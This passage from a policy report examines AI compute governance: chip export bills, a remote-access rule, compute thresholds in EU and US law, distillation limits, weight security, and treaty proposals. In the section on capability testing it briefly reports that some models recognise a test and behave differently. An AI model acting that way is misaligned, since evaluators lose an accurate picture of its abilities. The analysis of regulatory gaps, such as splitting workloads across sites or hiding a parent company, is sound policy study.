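- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

The Senate's July version included a further condition, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Before licensing less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale wouldn't reduce American supply or help unauthorised users get remote access. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, backed them on 3 December, but the package wasn't law as of 4 December.

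Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so limits on servicing would gradually affect the machines already in China, which controls on new sales leave running. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of facing a complete ban. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's objection to the bills. A longer-term risk is that Chinese buyers who can't get foreign equipment will have more reason to pay for domestic alternatives.

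### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import into China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing power over a network wasn't an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

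The new rule, in force since 19 November, mostly works around that opinion by controlling the chips a data centre receives. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to anyone who later resells the chips or changes their use. Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

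Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one foreign site without a license, but it still allows many experiments.

A company could also rent from several data centres that each stay under the limit. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres only if they are "linked", meaning networked to share work as one system. A large pre-training run is difficult to split across separate sites, but it is easy to split inference, experiments, or the problem attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. A customer could also hide its Chinese parent company, since the rule depends on what the exporter knows.

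The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centres with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

### Reports from cloud companies

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which satellite images can't show. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used maliciously. The proposal drew partly on a 2023 executive order that also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

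Billing records give an upper limit on training compute. For example, a customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. But the cloud company can't easily tell whether the customer did one large training run, a hundred experiments or a lot of inference. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's work, and customers have good commercial reasons to refuse. Reports from cloud companies also miss developers that own their chips.

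### Land and electricity

A gigawatt data center needs land, permits and a power connection long before training can start there. Planning authorities and grid operators could therefore make approval depend on inspections or on reports of how the owner uses the chips. In practice, they decide on grounds such as noise, water use and the price of power, and they have little expertise in AI.

A local restriction can move construction elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of the land and electricity they used, and many operators built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. Power approval also works only for large sites. The 760 H100s in the remote-access example draw about a megawatt, which a grid operator would have no reason to treat as unusual.

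### What the chip limits have achieved

The remote-access rule is too new to have measurable effects. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). This is a forecast, and a company that opposes a rule has reason to emphasise the harm it would do. But the forecast is consistent with what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

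Chip scarcity may change which problems engineers work on, but it's much less clear that it speeds up software progress overall. Some critics argue that chip limits backfire because scarcity forces engineers to become more efficient. Their main example is DeepSeek, which wrote code to work around the H800's slower connections and needed far less compute than American companies did for comparable models. The argument has some force, but American companies also want to save compute, since each saving lets them train a better model on the same chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so rivals with more hardware could use them too.

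A chip limit delays a company less if its training efficiency improves faster. Suppose a company loses two thirds of its chips and can't replace them. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the company reaches any given capability about one year later than it otherwise would. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the delay is less than six months. The true delay would probably be longer in both cases, because having fewer chips for experiments might slow the efficiency gains.

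### What the legal thresholds trigger

Chip controls limit the hardware a developer can acquire. Several other laws apply once a model's training compute passes a threshold. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

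| Law | Threshold | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate text, images or video | Document the model, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
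| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

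The American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one, and some models fall between them. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. In the EU, passing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can try to rebut. None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use.

Training compute is useful as a trigger for rules because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an auditor can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using it as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination, and using other evidence to decide what happens next.

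### How a fixed threshold erodes

If a capability takes compute C today and training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C / gᵗ

The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. It also gives the time that 760 H100s would need at 40 percent utilisation. This is the most H100s a foreign site can provide to Chinese companies without a license.

| Years from now | Compute at 3-fold a year | Time on 760 H100s | Compute at 10-fold a year | Time on 760 H100s |
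|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months | 10²⁴ | 38 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 10²³ | 4 days |

After two years at the slower rate, the compute needed to train the model has fallen nearly to the EU threshold. At the faster rate, it has fallen to a tenth of the threshold, and a company could train the model in under six weeks within the remote-access limit.

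The table describes catch-up progress. Frontier developers use better methods to train stronger models, and they also keep adding compute. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would go from 10²⁶ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years, which is 25 times the American threshold. A fixed threshold therefore continues to cover the newest and most capable models, and covers more of them over time. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

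The models that fall below the compute thresholds are those that match the capabilities of earlier frontier models. DeepSeek-R1 was competitive with OpenAI's first reasoning model on mathematics and science tests, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Distillation can reduce training compute further. At Scher's median rate of a 16-fold reduction a year, which includes distilled models, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 4 × 10²³ in two years.

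How much this matters depends on the danger. If the main concern is abilities that nobody has studied yet, monitoring the most capable models covers most of the risk, and governments have a year or two to prepare before the same abilities spread. If an ability is dangerous no matter how many models have it, a model below the threshold can do as much harm as one above it. Stewart and his colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders can fix a browser within weeks, but they may need much longer to prepare for models that can help with biological weapons.

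A legal cap on training compute would erode in the same way. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained at the cap two years from now would have nine times as much effective compute as one trained at the cap today. The increase might be smaller, because developers under a cap couldn't benefit from methods that save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results at a fixed scale imply a gain of about 1.9-fold a year, or 3.5-fold in two years. To hold capability constant, a government would have to lower the cap by the same factor. Barnett doubts that caps alone would slow the underlying research dramatically, and some treaty proposals would restrict that research as well.

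### Inference and post-training

The EU and California both count reinforcement learning and other post-training by the original developer towards a model's total training compute. As these stages use a larger share of compute, they push more models over the threshold. But some kinds of post-training add a lot of capability with very little compute, so they hardly change the total.

Modifications by other companies are harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The methods that Davidson and colleagues studied typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, so a company could greatly improve a model while using less than a thirtieth of the limit.

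None of the thresholds includes the compute used to run a finished model, although letting a model like o1 reason for longer can greatly raise its scores. A regulator that tests a model with little inference compute may therefore underestimate what a wealthy user can get from it.

### Adjusting the threshold

Governments can lower a threshold as efficiency improves. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year from January 2027.

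It is hard to choose how far to lower a threshold because Ho's range for the yearly efficiency gain is 2- to 50-fold. After two years, a regulator adjusting a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for these gains would lower it to 2.5 × 10²⁵ at the low end of the range and 4 × 10²² at the high end. Lower thresholds also cover much smaller organisations. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, but one of 10²⁴ costs $1.4 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford. A regulator that only wants to watch the few leading developers would instead need to raise the threshold as training runs grow.

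Rules can also use effective compute. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. This measure automatically accounts for better methods, but only the developer has the data to calculate it, and the developer has some freedom in choosing the reference model and the tests.

### Testing capability as well

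Regulators could instead assess what a model can do. The AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, based on evidence that includes test results and the number of users. This rule could apply to an unusually efficient model like R1.

A capability test, however, needs a finished or nearly finished model, so it comes after the developer has spent the money on training and perhaps after someone could have stolen the model. Results also depend on the tools, instructions and inference compute that testers provide, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently. The best models can exceed what a test can measure, as METR found with Claude Mythos Preview. Regulators would also need to choose which of the many thousands of models to test, and training compute is still the easiest way to make a first selection.

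### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying rules to companies rather than individual models. A company would qualify based on, for example, its annual spending on AI research. Its duties would cover everything it does, including experiments, inference, internal models and new training methods it hasn't yet used in a large run. This fits how companies use their compute, most of which doesn't go to final training runs.

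The choice of test creates new gaps. California and New York use revenue, but a company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, as Safe Superintelligence has done. A spending test would cover that company but miss a small one that distils a strong model or obtains a leading developer's methods. Companies could also divide their research among subsidiaries or partners, so the law would have to combine their totals.

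California's stricter duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and a high revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. In the EU, stricter duties apply if a model's training compute exceeds a threshold or if the Commission designates the model. The EU approach leaves fewer gaps, but the Commission has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold before it can designate it.

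## Rules on model access, weights and research

Chip controls can't stop a company from copying a better training method and using it on chips it already owns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), which outlines its draft treaty, describes software as "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes". The institute therefore proposes to control AI mainly through hardware.

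Rivals can also work out a secret method for themselves. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, o1, but four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. DeepSeek may have had help. It knew from o1 that the approach worked, and OpenAI has since accused it of distillation, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Even so, secrecy gave OpenAI only a few months' lead over a capable rival.

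A company can gain from someone else's progress by training on a model's outputs, stealing the model or the method, or reading published research. It can also use AI to make new discoveries. Each of these calls for a different kind of rule.

### Limits on distillation

The cheapest measure is a contract, such as the terms in which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of the companies' models. A company can sue a customer who breaks the terms or close the customer's account, but the customer can easily open another, and a court order is hard to enforce abroad. Copyright helps the companies little, because American law protects only works with a human author.

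Companies also try to detect mass querying. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in early 2026 made over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. Over two months, that would be 11 a day, which an active ordinary user might also send. A limit on each account would miss such a campaign, so the company has to look for features the accounts share, such as payment details, timing or near-identical prompts. These checks can also flag innocent customers, since a university that tests a model on thousands of questions produces similar traffic.

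Developers can also give customers less to learn from by hiding the model's written-out reasoning, which is often the most useful part of an answer for training a student model. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of the reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. This makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, since a customer can still collect final answers, ask for worked solutions, or have the model grade a student model's attempts. It also means that honest users can't see where an answer went wrong, and outside researchers lose a way to look for unsafe reasoning.

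In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In it, he committed the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, coordinating their defences and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing.

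A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further by requiring official assessments of these attacks, creating a public list of those responsible and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

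Critics question the motive for the measures and their likely effect. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats them as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Beren and Lambert both doubt that Chinese companies depend on distillation, and they give reasons to expect that the measures would have a modest effect even if well enforced.

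Limits on distillation also protect only closed models. Followers can still train on the full output probabilities of the best open-weight models, which in early 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Even perfect enforcement would therefore leave followers with slightly older teacher models. The gap could grow if open models owe much of their progress to distillation, because the limits would slow them too. The limits would not slow the company that trained the original teacher, so their effect is almost entirely on catch-up progress.

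### Protecting weights and research secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) gets everything the training run produced without needing the chips, data or method. The EU already requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to protect those models from theft.

Model weights are large enough that limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic can slow their theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. At a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, a thief would need more than three years to copy it over the network. The same limit would allow only about 2,500 tokens per second of ordinary text, so it suits a research site better than one that serves the public. The owner would also have to search people for storage devices as they leave.

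Research secrets are much harder to protect, because employees can memorise them and take them to their next job. Stopping this completely would mean keeping researchers at a sealed site with almost no outside contact, which few would accept. Less drastic measures, such as telling each employee only about their own part of the work, also make it harder for colleagues to help one another and spot mistakes.

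Stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them, whereas a stolen method can improve every later training run. The method's value depends on the thief's own chips, though. The Chinchilla correction, for instance, is worth little to a thief whose chips can handle only small runs. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, securing weights would matter somewhat less if developers rapidly scaled up the inference compute behind each answer, presumably because a thief would need just as much compute to get the same performance, which would make the weights less valuable to thieves with little hardware.

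### Publishing less

A company can slow the spread of a method by not publishing it. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, Anthropic and many others built their businesses on it. Leading American companies now reveal far less about how they train their models.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes. DeepMind's researchers could correct Kaplan's scaling rule because OpenAI had published it. That exchange sped up capability research, but safety claims need the same kind of outside checking. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to a plan described below, argues for openness because, without reproducible science, people outside the companies can't understand what is going on with AI.

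Companies could publish safety research and withhold efficiency research, but the two overlap. For instance, training on human preferences began partly as safety research and also made language models far more useful as products. Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders study its internals in ways that owners of closed models rarely allow, but the developer can never withdraw the weights if someone finds a dangerous use.

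Governments have restricted research before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the MIRI draft, cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone creates it, including a private researcher, and stays secret unless officials release it. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved. A similar rule for AI would affect ordinary business much more, because companies use the same training methods the rule would restrict to build coding assistants and customer service tools. It would also do little if only one country adopted it, since DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their methods.

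### Rules on automated research

The main existing limits on automated AI research are developers' own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level, which requires stronger security, if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. One way to reach the "critical" level is to deliver a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher.

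These thresholds describe the right danger, but they depend on judgements about productivity that even the companies find hard to make. A company can also revise its own framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

Reporting requirements would let outsiders check how fast AI is speeding up research. California already requires its largest developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those cover a narrower subject. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, along with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. More staff would help the agency assess the reports.

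A stricter rule would limit the computing power that a company may give to agents doing capability research. None of the EU, California and New York laws described above contains such a limit. In the model from GovAI, the supply of automated research labour depends on the inference compute that runs the agents, so that is the natural quantity to cap. The effect depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose a company's agents supply 100 times as much labour as its human researchers, and a regulator reduces this to 10 times. At the model's baseline settings:

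- **If AI can do half of all research tasks**, the company's research capacity falls by about 22 percent, because the tasks that only people can do were already holding it back.
- **If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks**, capacity falls by about 84 percent.

A cap would therefore restrict a company only slightly at first and much more as automation advanced, which is when a regulator would most want it to. But it would also become less effective over time, because if agents became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the same chips would do about six times as much research after two years.

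Enforcement is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. A company could describe a capability experiment as safety work or product testing, and an inspector would need to understand the experiment to dispute that. A limit on the number of agents would be weaker still, since a company could get around it by running fewer agents at higher speed.

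### A low compute cap and a research ban

MIRI and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, both base their proposals on an agreement between the United States and China that would put nearly all AI chips under joint monitoring, but they disagree about which route to restrict.

MIRI's draft aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be made safe. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Some near-frontier models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been only slightly over the 10²⁴ limit.

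Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored site. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring could hardly exceed that limit.

Better methods would undo this arrangement, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Countries that join couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

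Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for them. First, they expect the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling threefold a year. At that rate, a single H100 could do more after three years than 16 could at the start, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Second, progress can come in jumps. One estimate they cite puts the gain from the Transformer at 7.2-fold, or about two years of progress at once. Third, somebody might invent a kind of AI that needs far less compute than today's.

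Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

AI agents have since weakened that argument. The draft dates from November 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models couldn't do much to advance AI research. Their framework therefore focuses on training, though they accept that models able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference too. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. An agreement signed now would probably need limits on inference from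 the start, and counting skilled people would be a less reliable way to find illegal research.

### More compute and slower algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause large-scale AI research and new training runs for about six months in 2029. Forethought summarises the plan as letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

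That is a millionfold increase over nine years, or about 4.6-fold a year, close to the recent pace. The slowdown would come from software. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, it would multiply effective compute by a further factor of about 20,000 over the same period.

The case for this choice is that governments can find and guard chips much more easily than ideas. Extra compute can also make AI safer by letting developers use less efficient methods that are easier to monitor, such as reasoning in readable text.

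Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the controls would work. Auditors from each country would inspect the other's data centres, and both governments would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on safety. Companies would keep their model weights secure but publish nearly all their training methods, which would remove much of the commercial reward for finding a more efficient algorithm.

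| | MIRI's draft | AI 2040's Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising to 10³² by 2035 |
| Research into efficiency | Prohibition or close monitoring | Slower progress, by agreement |
| New methods | No sharing of prohibited research | Nearly all public |
| More capable general models | Not until experts can make them safely | Yes, under a rising ceiling |

Both plans have to last a long time. Alexander points out that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 after years of tension, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. This is a bigger problem for MIRI's draft, which might have to hold for decades. But a collapse of Plan A could be more dangerous, because by then both countries would have far more chips to run any methods they had agreed not to use.

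Both groups worry about secret projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as many as in Colossus 1. If someone managed to connect them all, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. How much a hidden project could do with that computing power depends heavily on how good the available methods are. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the deal would become impossible to verify once people could train dangerous models on university-grade hardware.

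### The argument from scale dependence

Forethought argues that both plans misjudge algorithmic progress. Much of the measured threefold yearly gain in efficiency came from methods that save more compute as training runs grow. Under a firm cap, efficiency should therefore improve more slowly than Scher and colleagues assume, and a research ban would be less necessary.

How much less depends on the rate. The table gives the time before a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that used today's methods:

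| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years until the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | The NanoGPT speedrun, at a fixed small scale | 9.8 |
| 1.9-fold | The MIT team's results at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.2 |
| 3-fold | The rate in MIRI's draft | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess, including post-training | 2.0 |

If Forethought is right, a cap without a ban would hold for roughly twice as long as the threefold rate implies. That would substantially help governments that want several years to prepare, but it is far less than the decades MIRI has in mind. The slower rates also come from runs far smaller than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the true rate at 10²⁴ FLOP could be higher. And past trends in Transformers are little help in predicting sudden jumps or entirely new kinds of AI, which were the other reasons for the ban.

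Gains from better data weaken the argument further. The twelvefold gain from newer datasets in the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website came in runs far below the cap. Forethought notes that filtering helps small runs most, so a developer under a cap would keep most of its benefit. A research ban might also miss much of this progress, because paying doctors to write training problems looks more like publishing than like research on algorithms.

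A cap would only partly limit distillation. A student model needs a capable teacher, so if the cap held everywhere, distillation could spread existing abilities but would soon run out of better models to learn from. Those abilities are already considerable, though, and spreading them takes little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's outputs took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, and no treaty can recall the copies of R1 that people have downloaded.

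Forethought's objection to Plan A is that more compute makes good algorithms easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers would notice it at once. Larger runs may also make methods work that fail at today's scale. Governments that let compute grow a millionfold should therefore expect companies to keep finding better algorithms, even without looking for them.

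This objection is strong for architectures but weaker for data. Cheaper chips don't make a large collection of expert-written problems easier to discover. Somebody has to pay for the collection, and it is big enough to be guarded in a data centre much as weights are.

Distillation is harder for Plan A to contain because a hidden project wouldn't need to discover anything. The plan would give people around the world access to steadily better models, and the project could train its own model on the outputs of any of them. Operators of the audited data centres could watch for mass querying, but the accounts involved might look like ordinary customers, as most of the 24,000 in Anthropic's case may have.
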